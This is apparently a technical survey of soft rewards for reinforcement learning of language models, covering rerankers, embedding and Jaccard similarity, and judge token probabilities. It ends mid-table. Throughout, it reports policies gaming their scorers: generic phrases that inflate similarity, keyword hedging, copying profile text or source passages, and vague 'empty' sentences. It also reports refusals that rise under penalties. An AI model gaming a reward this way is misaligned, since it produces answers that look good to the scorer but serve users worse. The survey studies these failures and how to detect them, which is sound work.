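A third option is to keep only the order of the scores. With four responses and no ties, the advantages are then always +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Ranking limits the effect of outliers, and the ranks can also come from a judge that compares responses in pairs. But ranking turns the 0.01 gap between the near-copy and the altered copy into a difference of one full rank, even if that gap is noise.

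The harm from a ranking error depends on the size of the error, although *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, argues that GRPO depends on order and that any ranking error misleads the policy. If the reranker swapped its scores for the near-copy and the altered copy, each advantage would change by only 0.06. Its error on the paraphrase matters much more, because the altered copy's advantage is 1.10 higher than the paraphrase's.

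### Score inflation

A policy can raise a similarity score without getting better at its task. In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to rewrite search queries for CLIP, which represents texts and images as vectors in the same space. The reward was the similarity between the rewritten query and the image the user wanted. On a set of Chinese image captions, this similarity rose steadily during training, while the share of searches that put the right image first fell sharply. The policy had learned to add phrases such as "real-world environment" and "atmosphere and mood", which brought the query closer to nearly every image.

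Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting each image vector z into the average of all image vectors, μ, and the remainder that sets the image apart, z̃. The similarity to query vector q is then

q·z = q·μ + q·z̃.

Generic words increase q·μ, which raises the similarity to every image. They don't help the search, because the right image z⁺ ranks above another image z⁻ only if q·(z̃⁺ − z̃⁻) > 0, which doesn't depend on μ.

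GRPO's subtraction of the group's mean reward doesn't solve this problem, because it only removes what all the rewrites in a group have in common, and q·μ differs between rewrites. The rewrite with the most generic words can still get the highest advantage.

*GRAPE* replaces the similarity with the rank of the right image. If that image comes r-th among N candidates, the reward is

R = 1 − 2(r − 1)/(N − 1),

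which runs from 1 for first place to −1 for last. With the largest of three CLIP models, training on this reward raised the share of searches with the right image in the top ten from 71.9% to 76.8%, averaged over five test sets. The comparison was with the same kind of rewriter before training.

The formula gives the same value to every one-place improvement in rank, which is a weakness when only the top places matter. Suppose four rewrites put the right image 1st, 10th, 20th and 500th among 1,001 candidates. Their advantages are +0.62, +0.58, +0.53 and −1.73, so the update favors first place only slightly over twentieth.

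The same idea could work for question answering. A developer could compare a response with its own reference answer and the references for other questions, then measure how highly its own reference ranks. A vague sentence about planets would do badly because it resembles many references equally. But the altered copy's own reference would still rank first, so this method wouldn't penalise falsehood.

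### Rerankers compared with general language models

*Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (Chen and Wu, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between a reranker and general models as scorers. Five models scored the same 307,319 query-document pairs from 15 search tasks. An embedding model chose ten candidate documents for each query, and each scorer reordered them. The table gives the average nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality out of 100 that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

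| Scorer | Type | Change from the original order | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B | Reranker | +3.25 | 57.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | +2.73 | 56.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | General model | +2.10 | 55.94 |
| None (original order) | | 0 | 53.84 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct | General model | −3.32 | 50.52 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | General model | −4.87 | 48.97 |

The 4-billion-parameter reranker did best, and the two general Qwen models made the order worse. But some of the reranker's lead may come from its finer scale. It gave the probability of "yes", whereas the general models gave a grade from 0 to 5, and six grades cannot order ten documents without ties.

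This experiment measures ranking, not policy training, and it tests the reranker on the task it was built for. A general model that is slightly worse at finding relevant passages could still be much better at spotting a false answer.

Chen and Wu also used the reranker's scores for a small GRPO-style optimisation. They treated the ten documents for a query as a group and turned their scores into advantages, but the updates changed only a vector added to the query, not a language model. This improved nDCG@10 by 2.07 to 3.27 points, depending on how many queries shared a vector. Training the vector to reproduce the reranker's whole score distribution improved it more, by 4.00 to 6.38 points.

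### Training on embedding similarity

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to answer and explain questions from Italian medical school entrance exams. They used GRPO with six responses per question and compared three ways of scoring the explanation: embedding similarity to a tutor's explanation, ROUGE-L and a language-model judge. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. In every version, the policy also earned rewards for a correct final answer, the right format and a non-empty reasoning section.

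Three other language models then compared pairs of explanations from the trained policies, and Pappone and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 1554 |
| Embedding similarity and ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| Language-model judge | 1481 |
| No reinforcement learning, earlier training only | 1485 |
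| Original model | 1467 |

On the usual Elo scale, the policy trained on embedding similarity would win about 57% of comparisons against the ROUGE-L policy and 60% against the judge-trained one. The judge-trained policy did no better than a model with similar earlier training but no reinforcement learning.

Accuracy was 0.581 with embedding similarity and 0.580 with each of the other two scorers, compared with 0.465 for the original model. All three policies earned the same reward for correct answers, so one would expect similar accuracy if the explanation score affected only the explanations. The experiment doesn't show that embedding similarity could teach correctness on its own.

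Explanations in this dataset all resemble one another, so Pappone and colleagues corrected the similarity reward by subtracting each response's similarity to an average explanation and multiplying the result by 4. The subtraction targets the same shared component that caused score inflation in *GRAPE*, although the two tasks are too different to tell whether it would have prevented the inflation there. The factor of 4 quadruples the weight of similarity relative to the other three rewards, but would have no effect if similarity were the only reward.

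### Training on graded answers

*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefBERT, a scorer built for training policies on long answers. PrefBERT is a language model with 150 million parameters, fine-tuned on about 19,000 examples that each contain a reference answer, a response and a quality rating s from 1 to 5. It processes the two texts together, as a reranker does, but it learns to predict the rating rescaled to between 0 and 1, (s − 1)/4. Its loss is the average squared error, so both the order and the spacing of its scores reflect the ratings.

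Li and colleagues used GRPO to train policies on general questions and instructions with four rewards: PrefBERT, ROUGE-L, BERTScore (which compares embeddings of the words in two texts) and a preference reward model with 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the policies' responses from 1 to 5, and four of the paper's authors rated responses to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the results for a policy with 3 billion parameters.

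| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Preference reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the policies trained with PrefBERT and the preference model about equally, but human raters strongly preferred the PrefBERT policy. The preference model's scores rose with length, and by step 60 the policy trained with it was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Liang and colleagues give an example in an earlier draft of the same work. Asked for a 66-word text, one policy wrote 688 words and another wrote 58. The preference model scored the long response higher, at 0.37 against 0.22, while PrefBERT scored the short one higher, at 0.82 against 0.45. Human raters gave the long response 1 out of 5 and the short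 one 4.

The size of PrefBERT's lead in the human ratings is uncertain. Its overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6). An average can't be lower than every number in it, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of graded labels from the benefit of a reference answer, because PrefBERT had the reference and the preference model didn't.

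### Training on a reranker's output

Few studies train a text generator on a reranker's output. In the three that follow, the generator writes queries or reasoning for a search system, and the reranker never scores an answer to a user's question.

*RaFe* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the reranker's scores most directly. Its policy rewrites a question, a search engine retrieves documents for the rewrite, and a public reranker scores each document against the *original* question. The reward is the average of these scores. The rewrite isn't part of the reranker's input, so generic phrases in it can affect the reward only by changing which documents are retrieved.

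Mao and colleagues tried the average score as a reward for Proximal Policy Optimization. They also tried two methods that use only a label, which is "good" if the rewrite scored above the average for the whole training set and "bad" otherwise. The labels reflected retrieval quality, since the correct answer appeared in 46.1% of the top five documents for good rewrites, 41.4% for the original questions and 30.7% for bad rewrites.

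One of the label-based methods answered 52.9% of Natural Questions correctly in the best-performing setup, which pooled and reranked documents from the original question and two rewrites. Searching with the original question alone gave 51.5%. This label-based method reached 52.2% when the labels came from a language model's success at answering the question. Across six test sets, it was never more than 0.62 percentage points apart from the method that used the full score. Using the full score brought no visible benefit, although the training algorithms also differed.

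*QReason* (2026) also trains a query rewriter, but its reward is the nDCG@10 of the ranking that a fixed reranker produces from the rewritten query. The paper warns that the policy may overfit to that reranker, and adds a second reward based on passages known to be relevant.

The third study, *RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026), found almost no gain. Its generator writes reasoning about a question and up to 50 passages, and a separate scorer uses that reasoning to rank the passages. In one experiment, the researchers froze the scorer and trained the generator with reinforcement learning, using the ranking's nDCG@10 as the reward. At first, all eight rewards in a group were identical 73% of the time. The scorer's outputs were continuous, but nDCG@10 depends only on the order of the passages, and different reasoning often led to the same order.

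Keeping only the 6,633 prompts on which the generator had done poorly cut the share of tied groups to 18%. Even so, 200 updates with either GRPO or Proximal Policy Optimization changed four measures of ranking quality by at most 0.15 points. Yan and colleagues suggest that the frozen scorer, trained on the original generator's reasoning, could not use reasoning written in new ways. The scorer also limited the available reward, with even the best of eight attempts on the difficult prompts averaging only 0.684 out of 1. Training the generator and scorer together, without reinforcement learning, improved the same measures by 0.35 to 0.60 points.

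In *RLRank*, Palchaudhuri and Yashwanth found the same kind of tie when they trained small language models to rerank documents, using rewards derived from a cross-encoder's stored scores. Their policies output either a complete ordering or a choice between two documents. Training stalled whenever all responses in a group earned the same reward. Partial credit solved the problem, and a 1-billion-parameter model then reached an nDCG@10 of 0.854 (out of 1) after 515 steps. A continuous scorer prevents ties only if its scores are used directly as the reward, without a ranking measure or a two-way choice first reducing them to a few possible values.

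## Finding and correcting reliance on shared words

A continuous score helps training only if the extra distinctions it makes reflect quality, but they often depend partly on vocabulary. A scorer may give a response more reward for repeating words from the question, the reference answer or a source text, whether or not the response is right. This lexical over-reliance occurs in rerankers, embedding models and language-model judges, and training on the score makes it worse.

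### Overlap in the moons example

The simplest overlap score is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words they contain between them:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The table compares each answer about the moons with the reference, "Mercury and Venus each have zero moons."

| Response | Shared words | Words in total | Overlap | Advantage |
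|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | +0.99 |
| Paraphrase | 0 | 18 | 0 | −1.18 |
| Altered copy | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | +0.99 |
| Partial answer | 2 | 15 | 0.13 | −0.80 |

GRPO would encourage the false altered copy as much as the correct near-copy, and discourage the correct paraphrase most. Adding correct detail also lowers the reward. A response containing the whole reference plus 13 other words would score 7/20, or 0.35, less than half the altered copy's score.

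### A smooth reward that trained worse than a hard one

In the first version of their study, from 2025, Su and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies on this score and, for comparison, on a binary rule that gives 1 if the response contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. They tried both rewards with REINFORCE, RLOO and REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE that takes its baseline from the whole batch. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

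| Algorithm | School mathematics, binary rule | School mathematics, Jaccard | College subjects, binary rule | College subjects, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 57.2 | 41.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |
| REINFORCE++ | 56.5 | 46.2 | 25.0 | 21.4 |
| RLOO | 58.5 | 44.6 | 26.3 | 16.6 |
| No training | 43.4 | 43.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Policies trained on the Jaccard reward scored lower in all six comparisons, by 10 to 16 percentage points in mathematics. The policy trained with REINFORCE ended up worse at mathematics than before training, because its accuracy fell on middle-school and high-school questions. The other five improved on the untrained model, some only slightly.

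Su and colleagues suspect that extra words lowered the scores of correct answers. The references probably made this worse, because those for mathematics average 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, and many include the reasoning as well as the result. The reward therefore depended partly on how closely the policy reproduced that reasoning.

A smooth reward can be worse than a binary one. The binary rule rejects many correct answers, but it rewards few wrong ones because a response must contain the complete reference to pass. Jaccard similarity rarely gives two responses the same score, but it often ranks the worse one higher. Such an error trains the policy toward the worse response, which is more harmful than learning nothing from a tie.

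Su and colleagues suggest embedding similarity as a better soft reward, since it should capture meaning. This would probably reduce reliance on shared words but not remove it, because shared wording also distorts embedding similarity, according to *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026).

### Why search tolerates the bias and training does not

Rerankers learn to rely on shared words because a passage that answers a question tends to repeat some of the question's words. Shared words therefore predict the "relevant" label in the training data, and little in that data teaches the model to ignore them.

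*Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities* (Hagström, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared six rerankers with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. On DRUID, a set of fact-checked claims with evidence from the web, BM25 put a correct passage first 66% of the time, and the rerankers did so 65% to 73% of the time. For all six, the first choice matched BM25's more often than it was correct. Cohere's reranker, for example, matched BM25 89% of the time and was correct 68% of the time. The rerankers tended to fail when a wrong passage shared many more words with the claim than the correct one did.

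The result depends on the data and the instructions. On questions about Wikipedia passages, all six rerankers agreed more with the correct labels than with BM25. For one of the six, the general model GPT-4o, a prompt written for fact-checking raised the score on DRUID from 73% to 83%.

In search, a reranker's mild preference for shared words does little harm, because it only reorders documents that are otherwise nearly equal. The documents also already exist, so its scores don't change what they contain. In reinforcement learning, however, the score affects the new text that the policy writes.

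Suppose a scorer gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds a tenth of the Jaccard overlap. In a group with the near-copy, the paraphrase and two wrong answers, the bias has little effect, since the near-copy gets an advantage of +1.07 and the paraphrase +0.92. Later in training, when the policy answers the question correctly every time, a group of two near-copies and two paraphrases gets rewards of 1.075, 1.075, 1 and 1. GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so it discourages correct paraphrases as strongly as it would discourage wrong answers in an evenly split group. The next policy writes more near-copies, and nothing in the reward counteracts this shift.

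### Keyword hedging in video search

This happened in a large short-video search engine. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, describe a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites a search query using the last video the user watched. The search engine's own relevance model supplies the reward:

r = (S_pos^1.1 / S_neg) · (S_pos / S_rand)^0.05.

S_pos is the rewrite's average relevance score against videos that users often clicked, S_neg is its average against videos they saw and ignored, and S_rand is its average against five random videos. Training teaches the model to prefer the two rewrites with the highest rewards, out of 30 sampled, over the two with the lowest.

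The relevance model had a mild bias towards shared words, and the rewriter learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant, such as both the car and the animal for the query "jaguar". These extra keywords raised S_pos and left S_neg almost unchanged, because clicked videos usually covered more possible meanings than ignored ones. Dividing by S_neg therefore cancelled little of the benefit, even though extra keywords can match ignored videos too. Similarly, subtracting the group's average reward did not correct for the generic phrases in *GRAPE*.

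A second flaw compounded the first, because the relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens of each rewrite and so did not penalize rewrites that hit the length limit. All the reward measures kept improving, and Wen and colleagues noticed the problem only because they also tracked the average length and the share of rewrites that hit the limit.

They responded by multiplying the reward by two penalties: min(25/L, 1)^0.05, where L is the rewrite's length in tokens, and 0.98 if the rewrite hit the limit. Both penalties are small, so a 30-token rewrite that hits the limit loses about 3% of its reward.

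Wen and colleagues tested the penalties by training the model on the same week of data with and without them. With the penalties, the average length fell from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens, and the share of rewrites that hit the limit fell from 82% to 38%. The full reward rose from 1.334 to 1.352, but it includes the penalties, and smaller deductions alone would explain a rise of about this size. The increase in S_pos from 0.374 to 0.394 is better evidence because S_pos excludes the penalties, but it still comes from the biased relevance model, and each version had only one run.

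A rewriter can also learn to repeat the user's query unchanged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, saw this when they rewarded a rewriter for the quality of the search results. The search model already handled the original queries well, and even sensible rewording often lowered the score. They attributed this partly to search models that had been trained on the same benchmarks and become sensitive to phrasing.

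Changing the prompt helped more than penalizing unchanged queries. The model changed 51% of queries and reached an nDCG@10 of 0.671 when the prompt told it to keep the query if it found nothing better. A prompt that encouraged rewriting raised these figures to 95% and 0.694. Subtracting 0.02 from the reward for every unchanged query then raised the share changed to 99.8%, but nDCG@10 fell to 0.692, probably because some queries were better left unchanged.

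### Language-model judges share the fault

Shared words can mislead even a judge that follows instructions. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), GPT-4 labelled some random or irrelevant passages as relevant after the researchers inserted words from the query. The effect varies between judges. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tested the same technique on two judges and found little or no effect.

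Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When asked for a yes-or-no label, the models marked 19% to 45% of passages as relevant when human assessors had not, and made the opposite error on 2% to 11%. Their labels also changed with wording that should have made no difference. The models graded summaries that kept a passage's meaning lower than the original, and graded longer versions of barely relevant passages higher.

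### Verbatim copying at LinkedIn

Reliance on shared words can persist even with a detailed rubric. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model at LinkedIn to turn a member's profile into a short job-search query. A good query names the role and perhaps the seniority or field, but leaves out employers, dates and local places because they would restrict the search to jobs like the member's own history.

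The training judge, Qwen3-8B, assessed each query on five criteria and gave it a grade N from 1 to 5, which was converted to a reward of (N − 3)/2. An early rubric did not penalise copying, and the policy learned to paste parts of the profile into the query. The average query grew from 14 characters before training to 106.

Liu and colleagues rewrote the rubric to penalise copying and added a rule that runs before the judge. If the query contains any six-word sequence (6-gram) or date range from the profile, the reward is −1 and the program doesn't call the judge.

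For evaluation, Liu and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B, a judge not used in training, grade queries for 1,000 profiles. Both judges' scores run from −1 to 1, and they treat differences of up to 0.03 as ties.

| Training | Held-out judge | Training judge | Characters per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.595 | 0.282 | 14.1 |
| GRPO with the 6-gram rule | 0.706 | 0.548 | 17.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.702 | 0.524 | 16.7 |
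| RLOO | 0.688 | 0.525 | 17.2 |
| Proximal Policy Optimization | 0.612 | 0.389 | 18.3 |
| GRPO without the rule | 0.559 | 0.374 | 17.1 |
| GRPO with the early rubric | −0.646 | −0.815 | 105.9 |

Adding the rule to GRPO raised the held-out score by 0.147, from 0.559 to 0.706. This was the largest gain from any single change once the new rubric was in place. GRPO without the rule raised the training judge's score by 0.092 but lowered the held-out judge's score by 0.036.

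It is less clear that the gain came from preventing copying. With or without the rule, queries averaged 17 characters, or about three words, so few of the final queries can have contained a copied six-word sequence. The rule may have mattered mostly earlier in training, or the two runs may have differed by chance.

For GRPO with the rule, the improvement over the starting model was 0.265 according to the training judge, which supplied the reward, and 0.111 according to the held-out judge. The first gain is 2.4 times the second, but reward hacking doesn't account for the whole gap. The held-out judge used a different rubric, with a sixth criterion that penalises needless refusals and overly general queries. It also scored the starting model much higher, which left less room for improvement. As a share of the distance to a perfect score, the gains were 37% and 27%.

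Liu and colleagues also conclude that GRPO is unusually sensitive to false rewards for copied text, since RLOO and REINFORCE++ did well without the rule. This is plausible because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward within a group and RLOO does not. But the table has only one run for each method, and the margin of 0.03 covers only the choice of test profiles, not variation between training runs. Proximal Policy Optimization also barely improved on the starting model, although it doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation. Supporting the claim would require several runs of each algorithm, with and without the rule.

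### When copied text really is more accurate

In the cases so far, the scorer overvalued shared words, but a scorer that scores copied text correctly can also teach the policy to copy. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to write long answers from retrieved passages. The usual reward for this task is the share of the answer's sentences that a checking model classifies as supported by the passages.

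A copied sentence is almost always supported. When people labelled one dataset, they found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of sentences the model had written itself. If s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that pass the check, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied, the reward is

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers, s_c was about 0.96 and s_a about 0.85. The policy could therefore gain up to 0.11 by copying everything, without writing any sentence more reliably, and a more accurate checker would not remove this incentive.

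The table shows Pham and colleagues' results from training that model on the reward. All figures are percentages except the word counts. An "empty" sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Answers found | Copied words | Refusals | Empty sentences | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 | 73.5 |
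| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 36.9 |

Under plain GRPO, the policy earned close to the maximum reward with short, mostly copied answers, and the share of known correct answers that appeared in the text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. The two standard defences caused other problems. Penalising drift from the original model held copying steady, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and emptier. Penalising copied words cut copying sharply, but the policy then refused almost two thirds of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut under plain GRPO. It wrote sentences such as "A film was made", which earned a reward of 99.8% but almost never gave the correct answer.

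GRPO adds to the difficulty because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have encouraged 72.0% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, and 75.5% of the informative, supported sentences the models had written themselves. This difference is too small to steer the policy away from copying.

Pham and colleagues therefore score each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if at least half its words lie in five-word sequences that also occur in the passages, or if the question alone supports it. Otherwise, its credit depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

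credit = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5).

A probability of 0.5 or less earns 0, 0.6 earns 0.26 and 0.9 earns 0.85. The advantage then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the response group. Copied, empty and unsupported sentences always get the lowest advantage in the group, so training never encourages them.

Pham and colleagues tested this method on four models and five sets of questions. In the median case, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38% and the number of supported ones per answer rose by 46%. No model copied or refused more than it had before training. Human annotators checked one of the models on 250 questions and found 33.2% of its sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. When the researchers removed the copying test, copying again rose above its original level.

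The method matches strings, so it wrongly counts a close paraphrase of a passage as the model's own writing. The trained policies also refuse less often when the passages don't contain the answer, which is when they should refuse.

### A test to run before training

A developer can look for these faults by varying a response in controlled ways and checking how the score changes. The table lists five such variations for the moons question, and its last column shows how badly Jaccard similarity fails the test.

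| Change | Example | Expected position | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | No natural satellite circles either of the planets closest to the Sun. | Level with the near-copy | 0 |
| Changed number | Mercury and Venus each have two moons. | Below the partial answer | 0.75 |
| Negation | It is not true that Mercury and Venus each have zero moons. | Below the partial answer | 0.58 |
| Keyword list | Mercury, Venus, zero, moons, planets, satellites. | Below the partial answer | 0.44 |
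| Copied source text | Mercury and Venus are the two planets closest to the Sun. | Below the partial answer | 0.21 |

The near-copy and the paraphrase should come first, then the partial answer, then the other four. Jaccard similarity ranks the paraphrase last and the partial answer just above it. The copied sentence in the table is true but doesn't answer the question. If it did, it should rank as high as the paraphrase in ordinary question answering, but lower in a task like LinkedIn's, where copying is a fault.

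The test takes five steps:

1. Choose about 200 prompts like those in the training set and write every variant for each. A language model can draft them, but a person should check that the paraphrases keep the meaning and the negations reverse it.
2. Keep the variants similar in length where possible. Otherwise a preference for long text, like the one Yu and colleagues found, can look like a preference for shared words.
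3. Score the variants with the exact training set-up, including the prompt and any length limit.
4. For each type of change, count how often the scorer gets the order wrong. With 200 prompts, a measured error rate of 5% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.
5. Put the variants into groups with real responses from the policy and calculate the advantages.

The last step matters because a scorer can rank true answers above a false one and still give the false one a positive advantage. For example, if the near-copy scores 0.95, the paraphrase 0.85, the altered copy 0.80 and the partial answer 0.40, the altered copy, which is false, gets an advantage of +0.24, so training would make it more likely.

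Yu and colleagues offer a useful addition for relevance scorers, which is to insert one sentence at the start of an irrelevant passage. For the query "do goldfish grow", one such sentence answers the question without using any of its main words, by saying that these orange fish get bigger throughout their lives. Another mentions "goldfish" and "grow" only as examples of words. Only the first should raise the score.

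Prepared variants catch only the faults a developer thinks of, so it also helps to examine the policy's own responses. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from each model before training and picked the one with the highest reward. This selection alone raised the share of copied text for every model and question set they tried. The same comparison can cover length, refusals and overlap with the prompt. It is worth repeating after every correction, since penalizing one shortcut can make another more rewarding.

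## Reading a soft reward from the judge's token probabilities

A soft reward comes from the probabilities that a judge assigns to its possible verdicts before it prints one. It separates responses that a pass-fail judge would score the same, but it helps training only if a higher probability of a favorable verdict means a better response.

### From two tokens to a reward

The calculation takes four steps:

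1. End the judge's prompt with the two permitted verdicts and a cue such as "Answer:", so that the verdict is the very next token. One prompt in Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, ends with "Is the response correct? Answer Yes or No only."
2. Run the judge once over the prompt and read the log-probabilities of the next token.
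3. Convert them to probabilities and add up the variants of each verdict. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a space in front are usually separate tokens.
4. Divide the probability of a pass by the combined probability of both verdicts:

q = P(pass) / (P(pass) + P(fail)).

Suppose the judge assigns probability 0.52 to "Yes", 0.20 to "yes", 0.18 to "No" and 0.10 to everything else. Then q is 0.72/0.90, or 0.80. If the calculation left out "yes", q would be 0.74, and changes in the judge's capitalisation from one response to the next would add noise to the reward.

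The division hides how much probability lies outside the two verdicts. A judge that gives 0.02 to "Yes" and 0.01 to "No" gets a q of 0.67, although it would almost certainly have printed something else. Judges can often put a sizeable share of the probability outside the verdicts. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trains a small policy to write answers that a larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, attributes to itself. In one test, the larger model had to pick which of two answers was its own. It put at least 90% of the probability on the two permitted labels in only 49.6% of calls on commonsense questions and 60.1% of calls on school mathematics. The share of calls that reach this threshold is worth logging for every batch.

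Some services return log-probabilities for only the top few tokens. If the less likely verdict is missing from a list of five, the fifth token's probability is a usable upper bound. Other services return only text, but the developer can sample several verdicts and use the share of passes. With ten verdicts per response, this estimate has only 11 possible values and a standard error of up to 0.16. The judge must also sample at random, since ten greedy verdicts should all be the same.

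Shen and colleagues adjust the score in two ways. They divide the log-odds of a pass by a temperature τ and set any score below a threshold to zero:

r = σ((log P(Yes) − log P(No)) / τ) if this is at least a, and r = 0 otherwise.

With a temperature of τ = 4, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.76. The temperature changes the spacing of the scores but not their order. The threshold gives all low-scoring responses the same reward, as a pass-fail judge does.

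### Expected ratings

The same method works for a judge that gives ratings. Instead of the most probable digit, the reward is the average of the digits, weighted by their probabilities:

r = Σ k · P(k) / Σ P(k).

Suppose a judge's most probable rating for each of two responses is 7, with a probability of 0.5. For the first response, the remaining probability is 0.4 on 8 and 0.1 on 3. For the second, it is 0.4 on 9 and 0.1 on 6. Both printed ratings are 7, but the expected ratings are 7.0 and 7.7. Ending the scale at 9 keeps every rating to one digit. Many models write 10 as two tokens, starting with the token for 1, so the first token's probabilities can't separate a rating of 10 from a rating of 1. The soft pass-fail reward is the special case where the ratings are 0 and 1.

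These averages contain information that the most probable rating leaves out. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of responses for which the preferred one was known. The average of the judge's distribution beat its most probable value in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied for 17% of pairs, and its average rating picked the preferred response in 72% of those ties. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 35% and 69%. The experiments did not train a policy, however.

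Using the average also has a statistical justification. In *REAL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that the mean of the true rating, given what the judge has read and written, minimises the expected squared error and maximises the correlation with the true ratings. A judge's own average may be far from that mean, so *REAL* trains the judge to reduce the squared gap between its average and the true rating.

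### What the soft reward averages out

Suppose a pass-fail judge samples its verdict z at temperature 1 and can print only the two labels. Then z is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so

E[z] = q and Var(z) = q(1 − q).

The soft reward q is the mean of the sampled verdict, so it has no sampling noise. A single sampled verdict has variance q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to 0.0099 at q = 0.99. Averaging K sampled verdicts reduces the variance to q(1 − q)/K but does not eliminate it.

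With REINFORCE and RLOO, replacing sampled verdicts with q makes the updates less noisy but leaves their average unchanged. Both algorithms calculate advantages by subtracting rewards from one another, so the average advantage depends only on the average rewards, which are the same with q as with sampled verdicts.

This doesn't hold for GRPO, which also divides by a standard deviation that depends on the same random verdicts. Take a group of two responses with pass probabilities q₁ and q₂. If the sampled verdicts agree, both advantages are zero. If they differ, the passing response gets +1 and the other gets −1. The first response's average advantage is therefore

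q₁(1 − q₂) − q₂(1 − q₁) = q₁ − q₂.

With soft rewards, the first response gets +1 whenever q₁ is larger, however small the gap. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, it gets 0.2 on average with sampled verdicts and 1 with soft rewards. So under GRPO, soft rewards remove the noise from sampling verdicts but also make small gaps count as much as large ones.

A greedy judge passes every response whose q is above 0.5. Its verdicts have no sampling variance to remove, and averaging them over repeated runs does not give q. Training on greedy verdicts raises the share of responses with q above 0.5, while training on q also rewards increases that don't cross 0.5, such as from 0.05 to 0.3 or from 0.6 to 0.95.

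### Four ways to use one probability

The reward can be q, its logarithm, its log-odds (log q − log(1 − q)) or a cutoff at 0.5. The table applies all four to the question about moons. The judge has the reference answer, and the prompt requires an answer for both planets. The probabilities are invented, and the other rows show GRPO advantages.

| | Near-copy | Paraphrase | Altered copy | Partial answer |
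|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass (q) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Advantage from the cutoff | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Advantage from q | +1.09 | +0.88 | −1.20 | −0.77 |
| Advantage from log q | +0.89 | +0.83 | −1.59 | −0.13 |
| Advantage from the log-odds | +1.29 | +0.56 | −1.31 | −0.54 |

All three continuous forms penalise the altered copy, which is false, more than the partial answer. They differ only in how they space the scores. The logarithm stretches the low end of the scale, so it separates bad responses from worse ones and treats the two correct answers almost equally. The log-odds stretch both ends, so the gap between the near-copy and the paraphrase is more than three times as large as it is with q. That gap probably doesn't reflect a difference in quality. To pass the paraphrase, the judge has to infer which planets are closest to the Sun, so it assigns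 a lower probability to an answer that is just as correct.

A pilot experiment in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* compared the same four forms in training. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters, and each run lasted 374 updates. The table gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points, on about 300 validation questions per task.

| Reward | School mathematics | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
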